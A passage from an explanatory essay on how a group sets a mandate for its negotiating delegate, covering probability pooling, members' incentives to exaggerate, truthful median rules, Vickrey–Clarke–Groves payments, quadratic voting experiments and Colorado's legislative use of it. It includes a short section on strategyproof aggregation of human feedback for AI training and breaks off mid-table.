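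The weakness of geometric pooling is that its result depends on how finely the group divides up the possibilities. Suppose Ana and Chen both give dry ground a 50 percent chance. If the only alternative is wet ground, geometric pooling also gives 50 percent. But suppose the survey splits wet ground into marsh and floodplain, and Ana gives them 49 and 1 percent while Chen gives them 1 and 49 percent. Geometric pooling now puts dry ground at 78 percent, though both members still put it at 50. Averaging doesn't have this problem, so it is the safer choice for a single decision. Geometric pooling suits a group that has fixed its list of possibilities and expects to keep learning.

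A group can also keep a range of probabilities. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, if one member's range is 60 to 80 percent and another's is 20 to 30 percent, the group's range must include some figure between 30 and 60 percent. The delegate can then sign deals that look good across the whole range and refer other deals back to the members.

### A procedure for the delegate

1. Ask members for their exchange rates between outcomes, and tell them to take the outcomes as certain. For example, ask how much finished settlement would make up for a lost unit of reserve, not how much promised settlement would.
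2. Have members share their evidence, then ask each of them separately how likely each outcome is. In Mongin's urn example, both people correct their answers once they hear each other's, though harder cases may take several rounds.
3. Combine the rates using the group's chosen weights, and combine the probabilities using a pooling rule that the group chose in advance.
4. Calculate what the deal is worth with the combined figures, then again with each member's own probabilities.
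5. If every member wants the deal but the combined figures are against it, look for a single probability at which everyone would still want it. If there isn't one, treat the deal as a bet and leave it to members' private credits.

Suppose Chen's rate for finished settlement really is 4.5. With equal weights, the group rate is then 2.5 instead of 4. Ana and Ben expect the outsider to build all 500 units that it has promised for 100 units of reserve, and Chen expects it to build 250. The average is about 417, or 4.2 units of settlement per unit of reserve, so the group should accept. Chen would still object, because he needs 450. But if the outsider agrees to pay in full for anything it fails to build, all three can count on the equivalent of 500 units, which is 50 more than Chen needs. All three members then want the deal, regardless of who is right about the outsider.

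## Why members exaggerate to their own delegate, and rules that limit it

Combining members' rates and probabilities works only if members answer honestly, and they have two reasons to misstate their exchange rates. They may want to pull the group rate toward their own, or to make the delegate bargain harder with the outsider. A rule that removes the first motive can leave the second in place.

### Pulling the group rate toward one's own

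Suppose Chen reports a rate of 99 instead of 9, while Ana and Ben answer honestly.

| How the group combines rates | Everyone honest | Chen reports 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 34 |
| Range-scaled utilities | 2.21 | 2.56 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

Under averaging, Chen can report 24 to bring the group rate to exactly 9, the rate Chen wants. Reporting 99 would raise it to 34 and block sales that even Chen likes. If Ana and Ben retaliate by reporting 0, the lowest possible rate, Chen can report 27 and still get 9. The member with the highest rate therefore gets their way completely when everyone exaggerates. If the group had instead recorded how much reserve each member would give up for a unit of settlement, Ana would have this power, and the group rate would be 1.

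Range-scaled utilities limit the effect of exaggeration. If Ana, Ben and Chen are honest, they give reserves 50, 67 and 90 of their 100 points, so Chen can add at most 10. If everyone exaggerates, Ana gives reserves nothing, Chen gives them 100, and Ben also gives them 100 to offset Ana. The average is then 67 points, a group rate of 2. That is close to the honest result, but the delegate can no longer see that Ben and Chen have different trade-offs, and Ana appears not to care about reserves.

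### Why the median resists exaggeration

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem that limits how well voting rules can prevent misreporting. Suppose a rule doesn't use chance, any of three or more outcomes can win, and members may rank the outcomes in any order. Then either one particular member always gets their favorite, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. For example, a member whose favorite mandate has no chance of winning may do better by voting for their second choice. The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no vote on a single offer, which has only two outcomes.

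The theorem doesn't apply to exchange rates either, because members won't rank them in just any order. Suppose the outsider names a fixed price and the delegate accepts if it is above the group rate. Chen gains from sales above 9 and loses from sales below 9, so Chen's favorite group rate is 9, and Chen prefers a group rate of 5 to one of 3. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning a person has one favorite point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction.

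With these preferences, nobody can gain by lying if the group uses the median. Chen's report is above the median of 2, so raising it changes nothing, and dropping it below 2 would move the median further from the 9 he wants. Ana's report is below the median, so she can only move the median up, away from her preferred rate. Ben has no reason to lie because the median is already his favorite rate.

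The plain median is one of a family of truthful rules. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, use a theorem by Hervé Moulin to describe the whole family for two values. If a rule treats members alike and small changes in reports never cause jumps in the result, it is truthful only if it takes the median of the members' reports and some fixed extra reports, called phantoms. A group of n members needs n + 1 phantoms, so Ana, Ben and Chen need four. Where the group puts them determines who wins:

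| Positions of the four phantoms (points for reserves) | Result with honest reports of 50, 67 and 90 | Result if two members report 100 and one reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 (the plain median) | 67, a rate of 2 | 100 |
| 0, 33, 67, 100 (evenly spaced) | 67, a rate of 2 | 67 |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 (the highest report wins) | 90, a rate of 9 | 100 |

No member gains by misreporting under any of the three rules, so a group that wants honest reports still has to decide how much agreement it needs before giving up reserves. When each member wants all the points to go to one value, only evenly spaced phantoms always divide the points in proportion to each value's support.

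These rules encourage honest reports, but they don't account for how strongly members feel. If Chen's true rate rose from 9 to 900, the median would still be 2.

### Three or more values

Medians stop working so neatly when the group adds a third value, such as clean rivers. Suppose members divide 100 points as follows:

| Member | Reserves | Settlements | Rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 30 | 10 |
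| Ben | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Chen | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The medians add up to only 90. The group could scale them up to 33 each, but Ana could then gain by reporting 75, 25 and 0. The medians would become 30, 25 and 30, which scale up to 35, 29 and 35. The gaps between the group's points and the points she really wants would then add up to 51 instead of 53.

Freeman and colleagues solve this by moving the phantoms. In their "independent markets" rule, each value gets the same evenly spaced phantoms, which all start at 0 and spread upward together until the medians add up to 100. In the example, the phantoms stop at 0, 33, 67 and 100, and each value gets 33 points. Ana's false report no longer changes the result. They prove that no member can gain by lying under such a rule, provided members judge a result by adding up the gaps as Ana did. That assumption suits a city budget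 better than a set of exchange rates. A member who cares only about the rate between reserves and settlements doesn't mind how many points the group gives rivers, so the guarantee doesn't cover that member.

Another truthful rule minimizes the total of all members' gaps, but it can ignore minorities. If 100 people want to spend everything on one project and 99 want to spend everything on another, the first project gets the whole budget. The independent markets rule would split the money almost equally, but it sometimes picks a division when another would suit some members better and nobody worse. According to *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), Brandt and colleagues proved in 2025 that no truthful rule can avoid both problems.

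Cembrano and colleagues also measured how much a proportional rule has to give up. They count a member's utility as the overlap between the group's division and the member's own. Their new truthful rule, UtilProp, always achieves at least

(2√n − 1) / n

of the highest possible total, where n is the number of members. For three members this is 82 percent. With three values, the figure never falls below 73 percent, however large the group. No proportional rule can guarantee more in general, even if it gives up on truthfulness, and UtilProp does at least as well in every case as any other proportional rule with moving phantoms.

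### Making the delegate tougher

So far the outsider has named a fixed price. If the price depends on the delegate's mandate, members have a different reason to exaggerate. Suppose the delegate and the outsider settle midway between the delegate's floor and the outsider's limit of 6. A floor of 2.21 gives a price of about 4.1, and a floor of 5 gives 5.5. On a sale of 100 units of reserve, the higher floor raises Ana's gain from about 310 credits to 450 and Ben's from 210 to 350, and it cuts Chen's loss from 490 to 350. All three therefore prefer a floor of 5 to one of 2.21. If the delegate used Ana's own rate of 1 as the floor, the price would be 3.5 and she would gain only 250 credits.

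If members know that the outsider's limit is 6, Ana and Ben want a floor just below it. Usually they would have to guess. Suppose they think that the limit could equally well be anywhere from 0 to 12. Raising the floor slightly improves the price of every deal that still goes ahead by half as much, but loses the deals where the outsider's limit was only just high enough. For a member with rate r, these effects balance when

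(12 − floor) / 2 = floor − r, which gives floor = (12 + 2r) / 3

The best floors are therefore about 4.7 for Ana, 5.3 for Ben and 10 for Chen, each higher than the member's own rate. If the delegate uses the median report as its floor, Ben will report 5.3 instead of 2. The chance of a deal then falls from 83 to 56 percent, but Ben expects to do better overall.

Moulin's theorem still holds here because members' preferences over floors are single-peaked. Members therefore report their favorite floors honestly, but those floors no longer match their exchange rates. A delegate who mistook 5.3 for the group rate could later give up 5 units of settlement for each new unit of reserve, which both Ana and Ben consider far too much.

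The idea that a negotiator can gain by being unable to back down goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Later economists applied it to choosing delegates. People may do best to send someone less eager for a deal than they are, because the other side then has to offer more.

But an eager representative is sometimes better. In *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, Harstad (2010) studies districts that send representatives to a legislature, which decides on a public project and on payments between districts. Reluctant representatives can demand more for their support. Eager ones accept less, so they are more likely to be in the majority coalition, which shares the gains and taxes everyone else. If the project needs only a small majority, being left out is costly and districts choose eager representatives. If it needs near-unanimity, almost everyone is in the coalition,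 so districts choose reluctant ones and the legislature approves too few projects. In a 2008 version of the paper, Harstad suggests that this could explain why people see the European Union's Council, which often needs unanimity or a large majority, as more resistant to change than its Parliament.

Ana, Ben and Chen face a similar choice if the outsider could buy reserves from another group. A high floor might then lose them the sale, so Ana and Ben have less reason to exaggerate.

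Experiments suggest that delegates can help, but people use toughness less than theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate. Responders did worse with a delegate if the proposer couldn't observe the responder's arrangement with the delegate, because proposers expected the delegate to accept a poor offer. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) report that responders in Fershtman and Gneezy's study gained from delegates whose incentives the proposer could see.

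In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment on splitting 12 euros, responders could commit to a minimum share before the proposer made an offer. Selfish responders should have demanded 10 euros, because the proposer would get 2 if talks failed. The responders actually asked for about half, or slightly more. In the experiment in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners of competing firms could give managers a sales bonus to make them compete harder. Theory predicted that they would, but they rarely did, which was sensible given how the managers behaved. Members of a real group may therefore exaggerate less than Ben does in the calculation.

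### When the group itself makes members more aggressive

Members may also honestly want tougher offers because they are bargaining as a group. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) models a group that repeatedly offers an outsider payment for a concession. The group doesn't know the lowest payment the outsider would accept, and how much each member values a deal changes from round to round.

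Suppose there is a single round and the outsider's minimum is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The outsider will certainly accept an offer of 6, which gains b − 6 for a member who values a deal at b. An offer of 2 has a half chance of being accepted, so the member's expected gain is (b − 2)/2. These gains are equal when b is 10, so members who value a deal at more than 10 prefer to offer 6, and those who value it at less than 10 prefer to offer 2.

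With more rounds to come, a low offer can also reveal the outsider's minimum. (The offer has to be somewhat above 2, or an outsider that would accept 2 might refuse in the hope of getting 6 later.) Once members know the minimum, they all want to offer exactly that, which removes the risk of being outvoted, a risk that a member bargaining alone never faces. Anesi and Buisseret prove that every member who lacks full control therefore favors more aggressive offers than they would alone. A rule that rewards honesty can't remove this effect, because these members aren't lying.

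The effect depends on members not knowing who will get their way in later rounds. In the two-round version of the model, if a deal's value to each member never changes, members of the current majority want the same offers as they would want alone. Ana, Ben and Chen have fixed rates, so the model applies to them only if their rates shift between deals, for instance as reserves become scarcer.

Aggressive offers can fail, and members who badly want a deal may give up power to prevent this. Suppose a group of five decides by majority vote. Members 1 and 2 want a low offer, members 4 and 5 want a safe one, and member 3 is in between. Member 3 would make the safe offer only if sure of controlling later offers too, so members 3, 4 and 5 can form a majority that makes member 3 a dictator. They might instead give joint control to members 4 and 5, but over more rounds the same thing can happen again.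 Anesi and Buisseret prove that authority eventually ends up with one member, even if the group starts with a unanimity rule.

That conclusion requires members to care mainly about the near future and to be able to change the voting rule every round. It also assumes that a dictator never has to give power back. Fixing the decision rule for the whole negotiation would prevent the transfers of power, though members would still favor more aggressive offers.

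Evidence on real groups is mixed. Anesi and Buisseret cite experiments in which groups bargained more aggressively than individuals. In *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) predict that group decisions can increase or reduce bluffing, depending on the payoffs. Their experimental results broadly fit their model.

### Strategic answers to AI systems

People who train an AI system have the same reason to exaggerate if they disagree about how it should behave. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under a method that tries to maximize everyone's average utility. In the paper's example, one person disagrees with all the others and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters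 to nobody.

Making the method fully truthful can also lower the group's average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k people, a truthful method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average. They therefore propose an approximately truthful method that estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows for errors in the estimates. People can gain less by lying as each person answers more questions. But the guarantee assumes that the system can change each feature of its behavior independently, which isn't true of a delegate who has to give up reserves to get settlements.

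*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead counts only which option each person prefers, not by how much. The system can settle each question by a vote, or pick a person at random and follow their preference. Under either rule, Chen has the same influence over an offer of 5 for 1 whether he reports 9 or 99. If the system followed a random member, it would accept this offer two thirds of the time.

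The loss in total utility can be unlimited in theory if a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the random rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and found that it lost only a limited part of the best possible total utility. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in their strength. Ana and Chen disagree about which offers to accept, so those two results are less reassuring for them.

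Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled answers gives people no reason to lie if they answer with perfect consistency. This result assumes that the trained system chooses at random, roughly in proportion to people's votes. If developers instead make it always choose the highest-scoring response, a small change in the scores can change the winner, and people again have a reason to lie. The result is therefore compatible with the finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues, discussed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), that people can gain by misreporting.

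### Spotting exaggeration and reducing it

Several patterns should make a group suspicious:

- Members' reports move apart after they learn how the group will combine them, which suggests that they are trying to pull the rate toward their own.
- Everyone's rate rises once a buyer appears, including Ana's, which suggests that they want a tougher delegate.
- Several reports fall just below the outsider's known limit.
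- Someone gives all 100 points to one value after making more moderate choices in an earlier survey.
- A member suddenly cares a great deal about something that never affected their choices before.

None of these proves that a member exaggerated, since members can change their minds or learn that reserves are scarcer than they thought. The group can also make these comparisons only if it collected some answers before members had a reason to exaggerate. As with refusals, it helps to ask early, ideally before anyone knows whether the group will buy or sell reserves. A buyer gets a better price by seeming to value reserves less, so members who don't know which side they will be on can't tell whether overstating or understating would help.

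Short of charging members for influence, the most useful remedy is to keep the exchange rate separate from the floor. Members report their rates, the group takes the median, and the delegate converts it into a floor using a formula everyone knows. If the outsider's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 12, the median rate of 2 becomes a floor of 5.3, which is what Ben would choose. If he reported 5.3 as his rate, the delegate would raise the floor to 7.6 and miss a sale to an outsider with a limit of 6. Ana and Chen can't gain by lying either, because they could only move the floor further from the ones they prefer. This remedy depends on members agreeing about the outsider's likely limit and trusting the delegate to apply the formula.

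If the group can't separate the two, it can also use the reported rate for its own decisions. In Harstad's 2008 version, countries choose less biased ministers when those ministers also make many decisions at home. Similarly, Ben would hesitate to report 5.3 if the group also used that figure to decide how much of its own land to build on.

Secrecy can help too. If the outsider makes one final offer without knowing the floor, raising the floor can't improve the offer and can only lose deals, so each member's best floor is their own rate. But Fershtman and Gneezy's responders did worse when the other side couldn't see their arrangement with the delegate, and members who have secured a tough mandate have good reason to leak it. The group could instead keep its members from knowing how their reports are combined, which would make precise manipulation harder. But Chen could still guess that a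 higher number helps, and nobody could check whether the delegate had followed the method.

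## Charging members for influence over the rate

A median resists exaggeration partly because it ignores how strongly members feel. A group that wants strong feelings to count can instead charge members for their influence, so that they pay more if they overstate a loss.

### Paying for what the others lose

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism takes its name from three economists who published versions of it in 1961, 1971 and 1973. Each member states what an offer is worth to them in credits, and the group accepts if the total is above zero. Each member then pays whatever the others lose because that member took part. For the offer of 500 units of settlement for 100 units of reserve, honest reports give:

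| Member | Stated worth | Total for the other two | What the other two would decide | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +400 | −100 | Reject | 100 |
| Ben | +300 | 0 | Indifferent | 0 |
| Chen | −400 | +700 | Accept | 0 |

The total is +300, so the delegate accepts. Without Ana, the others would have rejected the offer and been 100 credits better off in total, so she pays 100 and still gains 300. Ben and Chen don't make the others worse off, so they pay nothing. Chen still loses 400, because the mechanism doesn't compensate losers.

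If Chen reports −800, the total falls to −100 and the delegate rejects the offer. Ana and Ben miss out on 700 credits, so Chen has to pay 700 to avoid a loss of 400.

Members do best by reporting honestly because a member's report can change the decision, but the payment for changing it depends only on what the others report. Chen can block the deal for 700 credits, which is worthwhile only if the deal would leave Chen worse off by more than 700, and an honest report blocks it in exactly those cases. Ana pays 100 whether she reports 101 or 10,000. If she reported less than 100, she would save the payment but lose a deal worth 400 to her.

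If the members report honestly, the delegate accepts any price above 4 units of settlement per unit of reserve, because their gains and losses cancel out at 4, which is the average of their rates. The mechanism therefore produces the same decisions as averaging, but Chen can't dictate the rate by exaggerating.

The group can't hand the payments back to its members. Suppose it gave Ana's 100 credits to Chen. Chen could then report a loss of 699, and the deal would still pass by one credit. Ana would owe 399 and Ben 299, so Chen would collect 698, which is more than the real loss of 400. Splitting the money equally would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because the false report would still raise Chen's share from 33 credits to 233. The money has to leave the group, for example by going to a charity that no member cares about.

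Collusion is a bigger problem. Suppose the deal would really cost Chen 900 credits, so the group should reject it. If Ana alone reported 1,000, the deal would go ahead, but she would owe 600 for something worth 400 to her. If Ana and Ben both report 1,000, neither owes anything, because either report alone would have been enough. They gain 700 between them and Chen loses 900. Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, also mention problems with bankruptcy and people's willingness to take part. A member who stands to lose 800 credits but owns only 500 can't pay 700 to stop the deal.

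### Votes that cost more the more you buy

In quadratic voting, members buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The side with more votes wins.

Suppose winning is worth u credits to a member, and one more vote has a chance p of changing the result. An extra vote is then worth p × u. The price of a little more influence is 2v per vote, the derivative of v², so the member keeps buying until

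2v = p × u, which gives v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, members buy votes in proportion to what they have at stake, and the side with more at stake wins. With p at 1 percent, Ana buys 2 votes for 4 credits, Ben buys 1.5 for 2.25 credits, and Chen buys 2 votes against for 4 credits. The offer passes by 1.5 votes.

If the price per vote were constant, the members who cared most would decide everything. At 3.5 credits per vote, Ben would buy none, because a vote is worth only 3 credits to him. A vote is worth 4 credits to Ana and Chen, so they would keep buying until they ran out of credits or extra votes stopped mattering. A price that rises too steeply moves the result toward one person, one vote. If v votes cost v³ credits, someone with four times as much at stake buys only twice as many votes.

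Quadratic voting also makes it easier to return the money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that divides each member's payment equally among the others. Chen's refund depends only on how many votes Ana and Ben buy, so Chen can't increase it by buying more or fewer votes.

The derivation's weak step is assuming that p is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, prove that it isn't in a model where voters know their own stakes but only the distribution of other people's. Most voters still buy votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. But when one side is the clear favorite, a voter with an extreme stake on the other side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that a group contains such a voter is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size,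 so large groups almost always choose the side with more at stake.

Quadratic voting suits a union with thousands of members better than it suits three people who know each other well. If Chen expects Ana and Ben to cast 3.5 votes between them, Chen can buy 4 for 16 credits and avoid a loss of 400. Ana would then want to buy more, and the final totals might be a poor measure of anyone's stakes. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism suits small groups better if their members don't collude, because honesty is each member's best strategy whatever they expect the others to do.

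### Money or a fixed budget

Charging real credits favors richer members. Suppose a credit matters half as much to Chen as to the others, so Chen values the same lost reserves at 800 credits instead of 400. Chen buys 4 votes and blocks the deal. Under the quadratic price, Chen pays four times as much for twice the votes, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Many versions of quadratic voting therefore give everyone the same number of vote credits, which members can spend only on voting. Members divide this budget among several issues, and using more on one leaves less for the rest. Casella and Sanchez show what happens if an extra vote is equally likely to matter on every issue. With B vote credits and stakes of u_1 to u_K, a member casts this many votes on issue k:

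√B × u_k / √(u_1² + u_2² + … + u_K²)

Someone with 100 vote credits and stakes of 400 and 300 casts 8 votes on one issue and 6 on the other. Someone with the same budget and stakes of 4 and 3 does the same. A fixed budget therefore shows which issues matter most to each member, but not whether one member cares more than another overall.

This is a form of normalization. Each member's squared votes add up to the same total, which has the same effect as giving everyone's utilities the same variance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each divide 100 vote credits between 100 units of reserve and 100 units of settlement, in line with their exchange rates:

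| Member | Vote credits spent (reserve, settlement) | Votes for reserve | Votes for settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50, 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Ben | 80, 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 |
| Chen | 98.8, 1.2 | 9.94 | 1.10 |
| Total | | 25.95 | 12.65 |

Dividing the totals gives a group rate of 2.05, the same as variance normalization over the four combinations of these amounts.

The budget limits exaggeration here but doesn't prevent it. The group rate rises to 2.25 if Chen spends everything on reserve, or falls to 1.21 if Ana instead spends everything on settlement. The argument for honest voting applies to separate yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't cover a survey whose totals the group turns into a rate. Members would have less reason to distort their answers if they voted on a list of actual deals and the delegate acted on each result. As with other normalizations, the choice of list would still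 affect the results.

Storable votes are a simpler alternative to quadratic voting. Each person gets one regular vote per issue and some bonus votes to use wherever they like, with no penalty for concentrating them. In a large electorate, the best strategy is to put all the bonus votes on one issue, so Casella and Sanchez used a version with a single bonus vote. The group learns less from this version than from quadratic voting, because a member with stakes of 400 and 300 uses the bonus vote in the same way as one with stakes of 400 and 10.

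Even one bonus vote can help, though. In the underlying theory, support for each proposal is unpredictable, and supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average. With K proposals and a bonus vote worth one regular vote, the expected improvement over deciding at random, divided by the improvement under majority voting, is

(K × average stake + average highest stake) / ((K + 1) × average stake)

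If there are four proposals and stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average stake is 0.5 and the highest stake is 0.8 on average. The ratio is then 2.8 / 2.5 = 1.12, a 12 percent larger improvement than under majority voting.

### Tests with real voters

Casella and Sanchez tested both methods in May 2016 with 647 Californians recruited online. Participants said how they would vote on four initiatives that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bonds. They also divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered. The researchers then randomly assigned them to storable votes or to a simplified kind of quadratic voting, in which people chose between four votes with a weight of 1 each, three of 1.2, two of 1.5 or one of 2. To give the choices some consequences, the researchers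 promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposal that passed.

Both methods gave the same results as majority voting. Because one election per method is little evidence, the researchers drew repeatedly from each sample to simulate 10,000 electorates under each of four assumptions about how people use their votes. The table shows averages over these assumptions, using the points to measure welfare. The "possible gain" is the difference in welfare between deciding at random and always choosing the side with more points.

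| | Storable votes sample | Quadratic voting sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations where a minority won at least one vote | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain, majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share of the possible gain, new method | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority victory that lowered welfare | 11% | 31% |

The last row is a share of the simulations with at least one minority victory. When the simulations used participants' actual votes, these inefficient results rose to 28 percent for storable votes and 36 percent for quadratic voting. So a passionate minority that wins doesn't always have more at stake than the majority it beats.

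The two columns come from different people, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the methods. With the samples combined, 14 percent of minority victories lowered welfare under storable votes and 13 percent did under quadratic voting. Both methods did better than majority voting on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The welfare measure also gives everyone 100 points, so it can't show whether some participants cared more than others about all four initiatives.

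*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) tested the quadratic budget as a survey tool by comparing it with Likert items, which ask people to pick a point on a scale such as "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". About 3,200 registered US voters gave their views on ten policies. Roughly a third used Likert items, a third used a budget of 100 vote credits, and a third used both.

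People with vote credits revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once for people using Likert items, and spent 132 seconds voting, compared with 102. Their answers also separated strong opinions more finely. Among people who cast strong votes in favor of a policy, those who bought more votes were more likely to ask how they could take action on it. Completion rates were similar, at 65 and 68 percent, but people liked the quadratic survey slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the Likert survey. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some bought a vote on an issue they felt neutral about to use up leftover credits.

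Asking for information takes little effort, so a test with money is more convincing. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned 3,551 US adults to answer Likert items, Likert items followed by a question about personal importance, or a quadratic survey. Participants then decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give, if they won, to groups campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

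The quadratic survey predicted donations better than Likert items did. Going from one end of the answer scale to the other predicted a larger change in donations than it did with Likert items, by 0.59 standard deviations for gun control and 0.37 for immigration. The advantage over Likert items with an importance question was clear for gun control (0.38) but not for immigration (0.17). Results for letters were mixed, with a large advantage over Likert items on abortion and almost none on the minimum wage. About 6 percent of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1 percent for the other formats.

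These tests show that vote credits can help identify which issues a person will act on, but not that two people who each spend 9 credits care equally. Cavaillé and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

Better measurement may not change decisions either. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave Brisbane councillors summaries of residents' views from either Likert or quadratic surveys. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely with either type of survey. With only about 25 councillors, the pilot could easily have missed a modest effect.

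Filling in a quadratic survey also takes mental effort. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, compared two interfaces in a laboratory. One was a plain list, and the other had people sort the options into positive, neutral and negative before voting. Forty participants saw either 6 or 24 options, with ten people in each of the four conditions. Median scores for mental load, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

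| | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 39.0 | 33.9 |
| Sort first, then vote | 29.9 | 42.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Sorting did reduce how far people moved up and down the long list, and in interviews, those who sorted a long list more often described weighing broad priorities. All but one of the 40 participants said that working out their preferences was demanding, and a better screen layout can't remove that work. The experiment had no Likert condition, so it can't show how much harder quadratic surveys are than ordinary ones.

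### Colorado's legislators and the secret ballot

Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives began using quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which spending bills to prioritize. An earlier method had produced "this big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes, according to The Colorado Sun. RadicalxChange, which helped run the poll, reports in *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* that the poll gave a clear order of priorities among 107 bills after weeks of inconclusive discussion. Colorado Politics (2023) described a system in which each Democratic lawmaker had 100 vote credits to divide among bills awaiting funding.

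Lawmakers voted separately through RadicalxChange's website. The organization sent them the totals and destroyed the individual votes. A nonprofit group and a Colorado resident sued, and Denver District Court's *Order re* (January 5, 2024) found that this procedure broke the state's Open Meetings Law. The lawmakers argued that the poll was only one piece of information and that bills still had to go through public hearings and votes. The court replied that setting priorities is part of making policy, so the public has a right to know how each representative voted.

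The court called quadratic voting useful and lawful when used openly, and banned only its use without full transparency. Democrats still replaced it with a different process that April, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

The ruling concerns public bodies in one state, but private groups must also choose whether to publish members' votes. If the delegate publishes everyone's votes, the people whom members represent can hold those members to account. But members can also check whether their allies voted as promised, which makes collusion easier.

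### Collusion, false identities and misjudged influence

Under quadratic pricing, a coalition pays least for a given number of votes when its members split them equally. Ten votes cost 100 credits if one person buys them all, but only 50 if two people buy five each. In the running example, Ana and Ben would cast 1.75 votes each instead of 2 and 1.5. That would reduce their joint bill from 6.25 credits to 6.13, but it would raise Ben's share from 2.25 to 3.06, so he would refuse unless Ana paid him.

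Georgescu and colleagues therefore look for collusion that makes some members better off and nobody worse off. Such collusion is easier to find when there are several issues. Suppose Ana casts 8 votes on the sale of reserves and Ben casts 8 on a new school. If they both cast 4 votes on each issue instead, the totals stay the same, but each spends 32 vote credits instead of 64. They can spend the rest on more votes. A secret ballot makes such bargains risky, because Ben could promise to support the sale and then use his votes elsewhere.

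One person can gain the advantages of collusion by using false identities. If Chen posed as four members, 10 votes would cost 25 credits instead of 100. If each member received a fixed budget of credits, Chen would also receive four budgets, raising the most votes Chen could cast on one issue from 10 to 40. A group with a membership list can prevent this, but an online group with anonymous accounts may not be able to.

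Members can also distort the result unintentionally, by misjudging how likely their votes are to matter. Suppose Chen thinks each vote has a 2 percent chance of changing the result, while Ana and Ben think it is 1 percent. Chen buys 4 votes against the sale and Ana and Ben together buy 3.5 in favor, so the group rejects a deal that would bring it a net gain of 300 credits. In a large group, such mistakes tend to cancel out if both sides make them equally often, but not if, say, people on the losing side usually overestimate their influence.

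A fixed budget solves part of this problem, because members who overestimate their influence equally on every issue still divide their vote credits in the same way. But members may still spend too much on one vote because they wrongly expect it to be close or because they like casting a heavy vote. In the California experiment, 40 percent of people in the quadratic group chose the single heaviest vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24 percent. Casella and Sanchez found that the method worked better in their data when everyone also had one ordinary vote on each proposition.

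## Writing a mandate as a range of acceptable deals

A group rate lets the delegate compare two values, but the delegate also needs to know how hard to bargain, how much to sell and when to come back and ask. A mandate for selling R units of reserve in return for S units of settlement can define the acceptable deals with two conditions:

S ≥ floor × R, and R ≤ quantity limit

With a floor of 2.21 and a limit of 100 units, the delegate may accept 230 units of settlement for 100 of reserve, but not 200. The mandate should also include a target rate for the delegate to aim for. The delegate may settle for less, but without a target it might take the first offer above the floor. The floor can be higher than the group rate if members want to push for a better rate.

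The mandate needs the quantity limit because exchange rates usually rise as a value becomes scarcer. Suppose the group owns 1,000 units of reserve, and its rate climbs as steeply as the median person's did in Drupp and colleagues' German survey. The rate would rise from 2.21 to 5 after the group had sold about 280 units, so a delegate selling at 5 for 1 should stop there. Members' answers are less reliable for changes that large, so a much lower limit makes sense. To sell more than the limit, the delegate has to ask the members again. This differs from a hard constraint, which the delegate can't ask to exceed.

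### Three floors for the same outsider

The group's decision rule determines the floor. The table assumes the delegate sells 100 units at a price midway between the floor and the outsider's limit of 6.

| Rule for setting the floor | Floor | Price | Ana (credits) | Ben (credits) | Chen (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
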